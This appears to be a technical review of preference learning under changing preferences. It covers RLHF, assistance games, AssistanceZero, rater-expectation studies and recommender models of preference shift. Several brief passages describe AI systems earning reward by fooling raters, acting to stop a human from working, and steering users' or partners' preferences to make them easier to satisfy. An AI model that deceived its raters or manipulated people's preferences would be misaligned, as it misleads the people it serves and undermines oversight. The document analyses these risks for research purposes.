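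Suppose half the raters choose jazz over folk in the first round, which implies a gap of 0 between the two rewards. In a second round of the same size, 73% choose jazz, which implies a gap of about 1. Fitting both rounds together gives a gap of 0.47, which is too high for the first round and too low for the second.

### Many raters, one reward function

A change in who is answering could also cause such a shift. A HiP-MDP has a separate θ for each task, whereas RLHF usually pools many raters' answers into one r. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the data used to train the preference model. The rater's identity is one example, and a single rater's mood could be another.

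The paper proves that standard preference learning implicitly aggregates over hidden contexts by *Borda count*, a voting rule. Under this rule, an option gets one point from each voter for every option that the voter ranks below it. Take 100 raters and three kinds of music:

| | Jazz | Folk | Opera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 raters rank jazz, folk, opera | 120 points | 60 points | 0 points |
| 40 raters rank folk, opera, jazz | 0 points | 80 points | 40 points |
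| Total | 120 | 140 | 40 |

Folk ranks first, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer jazz to folk. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives the same order if raters compare every pair equally often, because the best-fitting model correctly predicts each option's total number of wins. It predicts that about 58% of raters will choose folk over jazz, but only 40% do. None of the raters has the model's ranking (folk, jazz, opera).

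The jazz fans could get the result they want by lying. If all 60 claimed to prefer opera to folk, folk's total would fall to 80, opera's would rise to 100, and jazz would win with 120. *Distributional Preference Learning* makes the general point that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the model. Such reports can change between rounds even when the raters' preferences stay the same.

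The paper's remedy is to estimate a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. In the example, jazz would have a wide distribution, since most raters rank it first and the rest rank it last. When the researchers applied the method to chatbots, it identified hidden context in the data and significantly reduced the chatbots' vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. A wide distribution shows that people disagree but not which group the current user belongs to, so an assistant that serves individuals still has to infer that from what the user does.

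### Assistance games

An *assistance game* puts that inference inside the task. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The human knows θ and the assistant doesn't. Their aim is to maximise the expected discounted total:

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(s_1, a_1^H, a_1^R) + \gamma R_\theta(s_2, a_2^H, a_2^R) + \dots\big]$$

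Here a^H is the human's action and a^R is the assistant's. The human's policy π_H can depend on θ. The assistant's policy π_R can depend only on the history of states and actions, so it has to learn about θ from that history. The game begins with a draw of θ and a starting state from a known distribution. The players' actions then change the state, but θ stays fixed.

If the human's policy is fixed and known, the assistant faces a POMDP in which θ is hidden. Everything the human does is then a report, with likelihood π_H(a^H | s, θ). When a listener gets up to turn the volume down, for instance, the assistant can learn from it without having asked her anything. It can also use what it has learned in the same episode, whereas the RLHF reward model stays as it is until the next round of feedback. (A chatbot trained by RLHF can of course respond to what its user tells it, but its training objective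 does not change when it does.)

The reward also has a different source. RLHF rewards an output for the rating that r predicts, so an answer that fools the raters can earn as much as one that helps them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the true θ, so an assistant gains nothing by merely convincing the user that the job is done. Laidlaw and colleagues regard this as a main advantage of the approach. Training on this objective, however, requires someone to supply θ, which a designer can do for simulated users with invented goals but not for real people.

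The assumption that the human knows θ is also strong. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops it for a robot that helps someone choose repeatedly among options while she is still learning how much she values each one. As she learns, her choices can change even if θ does not, so an assistant that treats her early choices as settled preferences will misjudge her. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) assumes that the human knows θ and gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for the setting where the game is repeated many times.

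### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for small problems, typically with about ten or fewer possible values of θ. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible values. A human and an assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and only the human can see the blueprint, θ. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

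The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. With a simulated human, the resulting assistant built none of the house. They think it failed because PPO had to learn to predict the blueprint and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy signal. Early in training, the clearest pattern in that signal was that placing blocks tends to be a mistake, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. The result resembles the turn-off phenomenon in control engineering, where a controller doesn't act because its estimates are too uncertain, and the uncertainty never shrinks because it doesn't act.

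Adding a bonus for correct blocks and rewarding the assistant only for its own actions raised its share of the house to 7%. However, the researchers point out that an assistant rewarded only for its own actions may have an incentive to stop the human from working, so that it can place the blocks itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. One neural network reads the history and produces four outputs:

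- a probability for each type of block at each location, which serves as the belief about θ
- a prediction of the human's next action
- an estimate of the total future reward
- a first suggestion for the assistant's own action

A search procedure then simulates possible continuations, drawing the human's moves from the second output and scoring the results with the first. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's placements and removals from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so extra computation while acting doesn't explain its lead over PPO.

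The researchers compared eight versions of the simulated human. Two acted to maximise reward. They predicted real players' moves badly and built much faster than people do. Three imitated recordings of five real players. These predicted individual moves well but built too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. The last three combined imitation with planning. They predicted moves almost as well and built at a realistic pace, and the researchers chose one of them for the final assistant.

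They then compared that assistant with two others. One predicted what the human would do next and did it when it was confident, as a code-completion tool does. The other was further trained to imitate an expert human assistant, which corresponds to the supervised stage that comes before RLHF. These two built about 2% and 3% of the house, compared with 26% for AssistanceZero. They did not include a full RLHF baseline. In RLHF for chatbots, people compare single replies, but it is hard to judge whether one step to the left was more helpful than one step up. The result is good evidence against imitation in this setting, but it does not show that assistance games work better than RLHF.

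Sixteen people also took part in a study, each building one house five times. The first build was for practice. They did the other four in varying order, working alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that when someone corrected AssistanceZero by removing one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

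The researchers assigned each participant one blueprint for all five builds, so a participant could not decide that she wanted a porch after seeing the assistant start one. The study therefore tests how well an assistant infers a fixed θ from what people do, and cannot detect any effect of the assistant on θ. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues propose a similar design in which one language model simulates a user with a written task and another judges whether the assistant has completed it. This would also fix θ in advance.

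### The three approaches compared

| | Hidden-parameter models | RLHF | Assistance games |
|---|---|---|---|
| What θ describes | How a task's dynamics work and, in the generalised version, its reward | How good an output or path is | The goal that human and assistant share |
| What counts as evidence | Changes in the state, and numerical rewards if θ affects them | Raters' choices between outputs | What the human does during the task |
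| Whose θ it is | One task's | Usually a pool of raters' | One person's, for one episode |
| Whether learning continues during action | Yes | No, only in further rounds of feedback | Yes |
| Model of the human needed | None, unless a person is part of the task | A rule that turns rewards into choices, usually Bradley–Terry | A policy that predicts the human's actions from the state and θ |
| What the model assumes about influence on θ | The agent has none while the task lasts | Neither the policy nor the questions have any | The assistant can affect what the human does, but not θ |

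All three approaches assume that the learner's actions don't change the preference. Assistance games come closest to representing influence, because the human responds to a state the assistant helped create. For example, if the assistant builds the walls too high, the human knocks a block out. The assistant has then affected her reports but not the blueprint.

### Why reports need a model of the person

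If a robot pushes a cart with a force of 10 newtons and the cart accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the cart's mass must be 5 kilograms, because force equals mass times acceleration for every cart. No comparable law links a person's preference to what they report. Someone who likes jazz and answers honestly gives the same answers as someone who hates jazz and always says the opposite of what she thinks, so more answers of the same kind won't distinguish them. The learner has to assume something about how people report their preferences, or find independent evidence about it.

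Learning about a physical system also needs a model, but the learner can check that model against what matters for its task. In Doshi-Velez and Konidaris's method, any estimated weights that predicted the next state correctly were good enough for planning, even if they did not match a real mass or length. A preference learner could predict every answer correctly and still serve the person badly, because its aim is to act well according to her θ, and her answers are only evidence of θ.

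The music service shows how much the assumption can matter. Suppose it asks a listener whether she prefers A or B, and assumes that she answers by the Bradley–Terry rule with the gap in expected reward multiplied by a consistency factor β. The gap between A and B is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for an A-lover and 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 for a B-lover. The service starts with a probability of 0.5 that the listener is an A-lover, and she answers "A".

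| Assumed β | A-lover says "A" | B-lover says "A" | Probability of A-lover after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.84 |

The same answer is weak evidence if people answer erratically and fairly strong evidence if they answer consistently. If the rewards are also unknown, comparisons can't determine β, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward.

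A learner has to interpret a person's actions as much as their words. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) considers a human and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes. At one point, the human can place a block on the side or on top. Only the side placement suits the first shape, while either placement suits the second, and she chooses the side.

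A robot that assumes the human is just building the shape she wants gives this move a probability of 1 if she wants the first shape and 1/2 if she wants the second, so the move doubles the odds in favour of the first. If the robot began with a probability of 1/4 for the first shape, it now has 2/5, so it completes the second. If its initial probability for the first shape is below 1/3, no move the human makes on that turn can stop it from building the wrong shape, however rational it assumes she is.

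Another robot might assume that she chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she had wanted the second shape, she would have placed the block on top, since that move fits only the second shape. She placed it on the side, so after a single move the robot is almost certain that she wants the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a class of assistance games, a robot that reasons this way identifies the goal in one step.

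Critics object that the second robot relies too heavily on people choosing their moves to inform it. In the example, if the human was just building, the probability of the first shape after her move is 2/5, so a robot that is sure of that shape will be wrong three times in five. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot responds more to the human's actions either way, which gives her more control over the outcome. That is a good argument for users who have learned how the robot interprets them, but a weaker one for first-time users.

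### Changing the answers while the scoring rule stays fixed

RLHF usually assumes that when people report a preference between two paths, they prefer the one with the higher total reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare this with the assumption that people judge a path by its *regret*, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. For example, someone judging by total reward would rate buying a winning lottery ticket above not buying one, while someone judging by regret would rate it lower, because buying the ticket was a bad decision even though it won.

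The subjects all knew the game's scoring rule, so the researchers could check how well each assumption predicted their answers. Among subjects who had received no special instruction, total reward predicted between 49% and 60% of the answers in the versions of the game without randomness, and regret predicted between 56% and 73%. Total reward, the most common assumption in the field, therefore did little better than chance here, although the researchers had chosen some of the pairs to bring out differences between the two assumptions.

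They then tried to move people's answers towards one criterion or the other. The effect of each attempt is the difference between the last two columns:

| Intervention | Target criterion | Subjects in intervention group | Answers matching the target, control group | Answers matching the target, intervention group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant number for each path | Total reward | 39 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
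| Show the relevant number for each path | Regret | 43 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train people to use the criterion | Total reward | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Train people to use the criterion | Regret | 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Train them in one game, test them in another | Total reward | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Train them in one game, test them in another | Regret | 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Change only the question | Total reward | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
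| Change only the question | Regret | 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people a number or training them to use it could shift their answers by more than 20 percentage points. Training on regret did not carry over to a new game, possibly because it was tiring. Subjects trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on total reward.

Many of these samples are small, and the statistical tests overstate how informative they are. The tests treat all answers as independent, but answers from the same person are not, and each subject in the smaller experiments gave about fifty. The researchers also excluded people who failed a comprehension check or made a glaring error, which removed 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment. The results therefore apply to attentive people who understood the game.

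In most conditions, reward functions learned from answers altered by these interventions led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's answers. One exception was training people to judge by total reward. Their answers conformed well to that criterion, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from differences between totals.

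The experiment gives one piece of indirect evidence about θ. After training, subjects rated how often they agreed that the path with the better number was the better path, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Those trained on regret averaged 6.3, and those trained on total reward averaged 4.2. The second group had learned to apply a criterion they did not fully accept, which fits a change in their reports better than a change in their values. But nobody asked them before training, so their agreement may have started lower and risen.

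### What raters believe about the agent

Reports can also change because the rater has learned something. A self-driving car might have two possible routes, a quick one along a cliff and a slow one inland. A rater who wants the car to arrive safely and soon should prefer the cliff road if the car drives perfectly and the inland road if it doesn't. Dandekar and colleagues propose that raters judge each action by what would happen if the agent then behaved as the raters expect, rather than perfectly.

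To test whether such expectations matter, they recruited 259 people and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, with each pair showing a faster and a more cautious way to drive the same route. All the driving in these pairs was legal.

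After attention checks and random removals to make the groups equal, 46 people remained in each group. The analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence, averaged so that each person counted once in the tests. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31. This is the probability that a random member of the crash group was more cautious than a random member of the good-driving group, minus the probability of the reverse. Without ties, those probabilities would be about 65% and 35%. Dandekar and colleagues call the effect small. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

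The video changed θ if θ includes a person's beliefs. If θ covers only what people want from a car, the video probably left it unchanged and altered only their beliefs about what this car could do. The second description seems more natural, but the experiment didn't measure how much people valued speed or safety apart from their expectations of the car.

Correcting such expectations can be useful. In a simulation on a 7 × 7 grid with two deadly squares, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often the agent's actions went wrong and how often a simulated rater assumed they would. A flawless agent scored an average of 7.92 when the rater assumed it was flawless and 3.47 when the rater assumed it was very unreliable. The most unreliable agent scored −7.36 when the rater judged its reliability correctly and −8.45 when the rater assumed it was flawless. Accurate beliefs were usually best, but a slightly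 unreliable agent did better when the rater assumed it was flawless.

They suggest that developers alternate feedback with training, and show raters the current policy's behaviour each time to keep their expectations up to date. This would deliberately let the policy affect the reports. If raters then became bolder from one round to the next, they might have come to care more about speed, or they might trust the car more. To tell these apart, a developer could ask them in every round to compare the same clips of a car whose abilities are fixed and known. A growing taste for speed should still appear in those answers, but growing trust in the car under training should not.

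## Inference and planning when actions change the parameter

If raters' values change from one round of feedback to the next, a model with a constant θ cannot represent the change. A model can represent it by replacing the constant with a transition p(θ′ | θ, s, a), the probability that a person whose preference is θ in this round will have preference θ′ in the next if the learner takes action a in state s.

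### Correct, then predict

Let b_t(θ) be the learner's probability, at the start of day t, that the person's present preference is θ. The learner takes action a_t in state s_t and receives a report o_t, and then the preference may change. The belief needs two steps to keep up. The learner first corrects it with the report:

$$b_t^{+}(\theta) = \frac{P(o_t \mid \theta, s_t, a_t)\, b_t(\theta)}{\sum_{\vartheta} P(o_t \mid \vartheta, s_t, a_t)\, b_t(\vartheta)}$$

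Then it predicts what the action has done to the preference:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta') = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta' \mid \theta, s_t, a_t)\, b_t^{+}(\theta)$$

The correction step applies Bayes' rule. The prediction step adds up the probabilities of all the ways a person could prefer θ′ tomorrow, either by keeping that preference from today or by changing from another. The POMDP update uses the same two steps in the opposite order.

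If θ is fixed, the prediction step leaves the learner's belief unchanged, and the filter reduces to the fixed-parameter filter. If θ drifts exogenously, the learner applies the same p regardless of its past actions.

As written, the prediction also assumes that the change does not depend on the report. That would be wrong if A converted only the listeners who enjoyed it. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) allows for this dependence in a model of how people's trust and satisfaction respond to a robot. In that model, the person's next internal state depends on the previous one, the robot's action, the state of the task and the observation.

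The learner's reasons for acting still cancel out when the belief is computed, because the learner still chooses its actions without seeing θ. But recomputing the belief from the log now requires knowing how each action affects θ, as well as what it reveals about θ.

A learner can become more certain of a preference without any evidence, by predicting the effect of its own actions. Suppose the music service plays A for 22 days and ignores every reaction. Its probability that the listener is now an A-lover should rise from 0.5 to 0.95, because a B-lover has only about a one in ten chance of still being one after that long. The service is then nearly certain of her current taste, though it has learned nothing about her initial taste.

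### The original preference and the current one

Because the service's actions can change a person's preference, the preference she had before the service acted may differ from the one she has today. The service can keep a belief over both preferences together. In the music example, only three combinations are possible, since an A-lover never becomes a B-lover.

The service plays A on three days, and she likes it every time. An A-lover likes A with probability 0.9, and a B-lover likes it with probability 0.3. After each day's report, a B-lover becomes an A-lover with probability 0.1.

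| | A-lover all along | B-lover at first, A-lover now | Still a B-lover | A-lover now, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Day 1, after "liked" | 0.750 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| Day 1, after possible conversion | 0.750 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.775 |
| Day 2, after "liked" | 0.882 | 0.029 | 0.088 | 0.912 |
| Day 2, after possible conversion | 0.882 | 0.038 | 0.079 | 0.921 |
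| Day 3, after "liked" | 0.932 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.972 |

For each report, the service multiplies the first two columns by 0.9 and the third by 0.3, then rescales so that the three add up to 1. On day 2, for instance, the products are 0.675, 0.0225 and 0.0675. They add up to 0.765, and 0.675/0.765 = 0.882. For each possible conversion, it moves a tenth of the third column into the second. (Some rows look off by 0.001 because of rounding.)

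Counting the possible histories gives the same result. An A-lover likes three plays in a row with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Someone who began as a B-lover can do it in three ways:

- She is still a B-lover on day 3: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.02187
- She converts after day 1: 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.02430
- She converts after day 2: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.00729

These add up to 0.05346. The prior is even, so it cancels, and with θ₁ for the original preference and θ₃ for the preference on day 3:

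$$P(\theta_1 = \theta_A \mid \text{three likes}) = \frac{0.729}{0.729 + 0.05346} \approx 0.932$$

$$P(\theta_3 = \theta_A \mid \text{three likes}) = \frac{0.729 + 0.02430 + 0.00729}{0.729 + 0.05346} \approx 0.972$$

The second figure describes her when she gives the third report. Allowing for a conversion afterwards raises it to 0.975.

The fixed-θ learner's answer of 0.964 is too high for the original preference, because some of the likes may have come after a conversion, and too low for the current preference, because it leaves out conversions.

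These errors are small, but one of them never goes away. As the likes continue, the fixed-θ learner's probability approaches 1. For someone who began as a B-lover, the probability of n likes in a row is

$$\tfrac{1}{21}(0.9)^n + \tfrac{20}{21}(0.27)^n$$

and for an A-lover it is 0.9ⁿ. The second term soon becomes negligible, so the odds that she was an A-lover from the start level off at 21 to 1, a probability of 0.955. A listener converted early on reacts exactly like one who loved A all along, so further plays of A cannot tell them apart.

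The order of the reports now matters as well, which it did not with a fixed θ.

| Reports on three plays of A | Fixed-θ filter | A-lover at the start | A-lover on day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disliked, liked, liked | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Liked, liked, disliked | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

A conversion would produce an early dislike followed by likes, so the two answers differ widely for that sequence. When the dislike comes last, a conversion is unlikely, so the answers nearly agree.

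### What planning can keep

The pair (s, θ) of state and preference is itself the state of an ordinary POMDP, so a belief that includes the effects of actions is still enough for planning. The equation for Bayes-adaptive planning stays the same, except that the planner now has to compute the next belief, b′, with both steps.

This holds if the reward depends on the listener's current preference. If a designer wants the service to satisfy the tastes the listener arrived with, the belief must cover the pair of original and current preferences, as in the table above. With this larger belief, the service can also distinguish a taste it found from one it created.

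Two common shortcuts fail. One is the fixed-θ filter. The other is to compute the belief correctly but then plan as though θ will stay where it is. Suppose the service knows that a listener is a B-lover and is considering ten days of A. A planner that treats her taste as constant expects 10 × 0.3 = 3 likes. In fact she is still a B-lover on day t with probability 0.9ᵗ⁻¹, so the expected number is

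$$\sum_{t=1}^{10} \left(0.9 - 0.6 \times 0.9^{\,t-1}\right) \approx 5.1$$

Ten days of B would bring 6 likes, so B is still better, but by much less than the planner estimates. Computing the best policy for each value of θ in advance and looking it up later fails for the same reason, at least if those policies assume that θ won't change. Correcting the planner has a drawback, because a planner that predicts conversions can also choose actions to cause them.

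### Did playing A reveal the taste or create it?

All these calculations assume that the conversion rate is known to be 0.1. A real service would have to estimate the rate from data, and data from a single policy may not be enough to determine it.

Suppose a service has only ever played A. On day 1, 60% of listeners like it, and by day 11 about 80% do. One explanation is the model above, in which half the listeners begin as B-lovers and each play may convert them. Another is that everyone was already an A-lover, but half of them hadn't realised it. These listeners report liking A with probability 0.3 until a play makes them realise it, which happens with probability 0.1 per play. After that, their reports follow the same pattern as other A-lovers' reports. A third explanation is that B-lovers turn into A-lovers at the same rate whatever the service plays, perhaps because A is in fashion.

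As long as the service plays only A, the three explanations give every possible sequence of reports the same probability. A million more listeners would not help, but playing something else would:

| Share of listeners who like the music | Playing A creates the taste | Playing A reveals the taste | The taste grows regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on day 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A on day 11, after ten days of A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
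| A on day 11, after ten days of B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B on day 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Giving some listeners ten days of B shows whether the plays of A had an effect. Playing B on day 1 shows whether there were any B-lovers to convert, since an A-lover who hasn't yet recognised her taste should still dislike B.

The service has to choose these listeners at random. A service normally plays A to people who seem to like it, so those who have heard A the most will tend to like it the most, even if hearing it has never changed anyone's preference. An analyst can in principle correct for this if the log records everything the service used to make its choices, but the log is incomplete if an editor also picked songs on a hunch.

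Measurements outside the service can also help. What a listener plays at home after a year with the service can show whether her taste has changed or only the way she rates songs in the app. But a taste the service created would also show up in what she plays at home, so determining whether the service created it requires a measurement from before the first recommendation or a comparison with similar people who never used the service.

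The "revealed" explanation is realistic. Giles and Chan (2020) point out in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* that people may not know how much they enjoy a genre until they have tried it. They simulated a demonstrator with fixed goals who was still learning how to reach them in a small grid world. The learner inferring those goals began with a 4% probability on the true reward function, out of 25 possible ones. When it wrongly assumed that the demonstrator had nothing left to learn, this probability had hardly risen after 181 demonstrations. A learner that allowed for the demonstrator's learning usually did well, even when it had the details of that learning wrong.

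Changes in behaviour can also reveal a person's preferences. In one of their examples, someone chooses between two buttons that each give an apple or a banana at random. If she has nothing to learn, her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she prefers, but if she is still learning, she tends to press a button again when it has just given her the fruit she likes. A learner that attributed every change in behaviour to a change in θ would ignore this evidence.

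### Robots that model a changing partner

Robotics researchers have implemented both kinds of transition. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) extends the HiP-MDP by letting the hidden parameter z change between episodes according to p(zⁱ⁺¹ | zⁱ). One motivating example is a robot that helps someone whose preferences gradually change. The transition does not depend on the robot's actions, so the drift is exogenous.

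The LILAC algorithm learns to infer z from each episode, to predict the next z from the past ones, and to choose actions given the prediction. In four simulated tasks with moving goals, changing winds or varying loads, it earned higher and steadier rewards than three methods that did not model the drift. One of these, a standard algorithm called SAC, pooled its experience from all episodes and learned a compromise that suited none of them especially well. LILAC did about equally well whether the goal moved slowly or four times as fast, and it matched SAC when the goal did not move. However, LILAC does not revise its prediction during an episode, so it can't detect a preference change partway through.

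Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, added the missing arrow. In their model, z is another agent's strategy. It stays constant during an interaction and then changes in response to what happened:

$$z^{i+1} \sim f(\cdot \mid z^i, \tau^i)$$

Here τⁱ is the robot's experience in interaction i, including its own actions. A neural network learns to predict the other agent's next strategy from the last interaction. It is trained only on how well its predictions account for the movements and rewards that follow, since the robot never observes a strategy directly. The robot then maximises its total reward over many interactions. Influencing the other agent increases that total when some strategies are easier to deal with than others, even though the robot gets no separate reward for influence.

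In one simulation, the robot chases a hidden target that moves around a circle. The target steps clockwise if the robot finished the last round inside the circle and anticlockwise if it finished outside. LILAC couldn't predict the target and waited in the middle. A version of the new method that planned only for the current round chased the target accurately wherever it went. The full version, LILI, stopped short of the target or overshot it to keep it near the robot's starting point, and earned more reward than either.

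The researchers also had two robot arms play air hockey. The shooter always aimed away from where the blocker had last made a save. SAC blocked 44% of the last 100 shots and LILI blocked 91%. The blocker got a bonus for saves on the left, and LILI drew 41% of the shots there, while shots against the version that ignored influence were spread evenly over left, middle and right.

The shooter's rule was simple and never changed, so its response was easy to learn. Results with people are more limited. Against one expert human, the version of LILI that ignored influence blocked 29 of 40 shots and SAC blocked 18. The researchers planned to test full LILI on people but found it too brittle. It had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which failed when humans shot less precisely than the robot.

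Later methods extended this in two ways. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021) trains the robot to steer its partner towards a stable strategy. Applied to preferences, such a method would make the fixed-θ assumption true by changing the person. *RILI* (2022) handles partners who respond to the robot in different ways, whereas LILI assumes a single response rule. A preference learner would need something similar, since the same playlist may change one listener's taste and bore another.

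### Models of taste under recommendation

A modeller of recommendations can take the transition from existing theory or learn it from data, as *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, take theirs from work on how opinions polarise. They represent a person's preference p and each item q as vectors of length 1. Their inner product, p·q, is the person's affinity for the item, from −1 (complete dislike) to 1 (a perfect match). After each recommendation, the preference moves:

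$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t \cdot q_t)\, q_t$$

The number η sets how impressionable the person is, and the result is rescaled to length 1. People move towards what they like and away from what they dislike. If the system keeps recommending the same item, the affinity y_t = p_t·q satisfies

$$\frac{1}{y_t^2} - 1 = \frac{1}{(1+\eta)^{2t}}\left(\frac{1}{y_0^2} - 1\right)$$

With η = 0.1, an affinity of 0.2 becomes 0.47 after ten recommendations and 0.81 after twenty. An affinity of −0.2 goes to −0.81.

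To get high ratings, the system therefore only needs to find something the person slightly likes and keep recommending it. Dean and Morgenstern show that the total shortfall from a perfect score then stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. They are more interested in the harder goal of keeping p_t close to the original p₀. If the system knows p₀ and has a rich enough choice of items, it can mix them so that their pulls leave the preference roughly where it was. The shortfall on this measure grows only with the logarithm of time.

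If p₀ is unknown, the system has to estimate it from reactions to recommendations that are already changing p. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which this is possible, and the update rule shows how. Suppose a listener begins with an affinity of 0.2 for one item and 0.5 for a second, unrelated one. After twenty recommendations of the first, her affinity for the second has dropped to 0.30, because her preference vector has turned away from it. If η is known, the system can work backwards from 0.30 to 0.5. A system that assumes fixed preferences would record 0.30 as her taste, even though its own recommendations caused the drop.

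The correction is only as accurate as the rule. In this model, liking something always leads to liking it more. The model leaves out boredom, which Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge has the opposite effect.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, learn the transition from data instead. They assume a known rule for how people choose from a list, given their preferences. A neural network reads a user's past lists and choices and outputs a belief about her next preferences. The choice rule turns this belief into a prediction of her next choice, and they train the network to improve that prediction. To predict how a new recommender would change her preferences, they let it pick a list, simulate her choice, add both to her history, and repeat.

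With simulated users, this method predicted the shifts almost as well as knowing the true dynamics did. With real users it would face the identification problem, because a new recommender produces histories unlike any in the log. The researchers hope that real logs come from many different policies, which would provide the variation that was missing when the service played only A. The method also needs the correct choice rule, because errors in the rule would bias the network's estimates of preferences.

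### Users who resist

In these models the user simply responds. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, let her decide whether to click, knowing that clicking may change her. Her opinion x lies between −1 and 1. If she clicks on an item with position u, her next opinion is

$$x_k = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_{k-1} + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,u_{k-1}$$

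where α is the pull of her original opinion x₀ and β is the pull of her latest one. If she doesn't click, the last term disappears and the other two weights are scaled up to add to 1.

With α = β = 0.2, the opinion of someone who starts at −1, firmly against some policy, and always clicks on articles at +1 settles at 0.5, moderately in favour. If she then stops clicking, her distance from her original opinion halves at every step, and after five steps she is back to about −0.95. A user can keep her long-run drift within a limit she has set by clicking less whenever she has drifted too far.

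In this model, the original opinion always keeps some pull, so a break from the platform is enough to measure it. Dean and Morgenstern's model has no such pull, and in the music example conversion is permanent, so a break would reveal nothing about the original preference. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh justify the pull with psychological work suggesting that people return to a baseline after temporary changes. That may be true of moods and passing enthusiasms, but it is doubtful for tastes someone has held for years.

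Their follow-up, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), adds friends to the model. Even if a user stops clicking altogether, her friends keep clicking and pass some of the platform's influence on to her, so a break no longer gives a clean measurement.

Resistance also makes clicks harder to interpret. A user who skips an article because she fears it will persuade her looks the same in the log as one who finds it dull, so a learner that treats every skip as dislike will misjudge her preferences.

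### Trust and skill as hidden states

Tsoi and colleagues want robots to influence people's internal states deliberately, for example by slowing down to rebuild a user's trust. They count waiting as an action, since a robot that does nothing may also lose trust. They worry most that a robot able to influence someone's state for the better can use the same mechanism for the worse, which they call *influential inseparability*. They argue for modelling the influence explicitly so that designers can limit it, for instance by capping how fast a robot may change someone's trust.

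The evidence is preliminary. Students steered a four-legged robot after being told to drive it either competently or incompetently, and observers who did not know the instruction rated its competence. The ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. The robot's behaviour changed what people thought of it, but mostly because they noticed how well it moved. The study therefore shows a change in their beliefs about the robot and provides little evidence about what they value.

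A coach is a clear example of a system that is supposed to change a hidden state. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, built one for racing simulated drones. In their model, θ is the learner's skill, from 0 to 1. The coach blends an expert's steering with the learner's, and each success or failure may change θ. During training in simulation, the coach's reward is the gain in skill, θ_t − θ_{t−1}. Rewarding the coach for changing θ is reasonable because the coach and the learner agree that more skill is better, whereas a system that changes someone's taste in music has no such agreement to rely on.

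Thirty-three people, mostly novices, each trained for about 40 minutes with one of three coaches. Those with the new coach cut their lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% for those whose coach withdrew its help on a fixed schedule and 6.2% for those whose coach corrected them as little as possible. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. The new coach also did better in each direct comparison, but with 11 people in each group, the p-values ranged from 0.09 to 0.16. The study therefore gives good evidence that people improved with the new coach, but only suggestive evidence that it works better than the other two.

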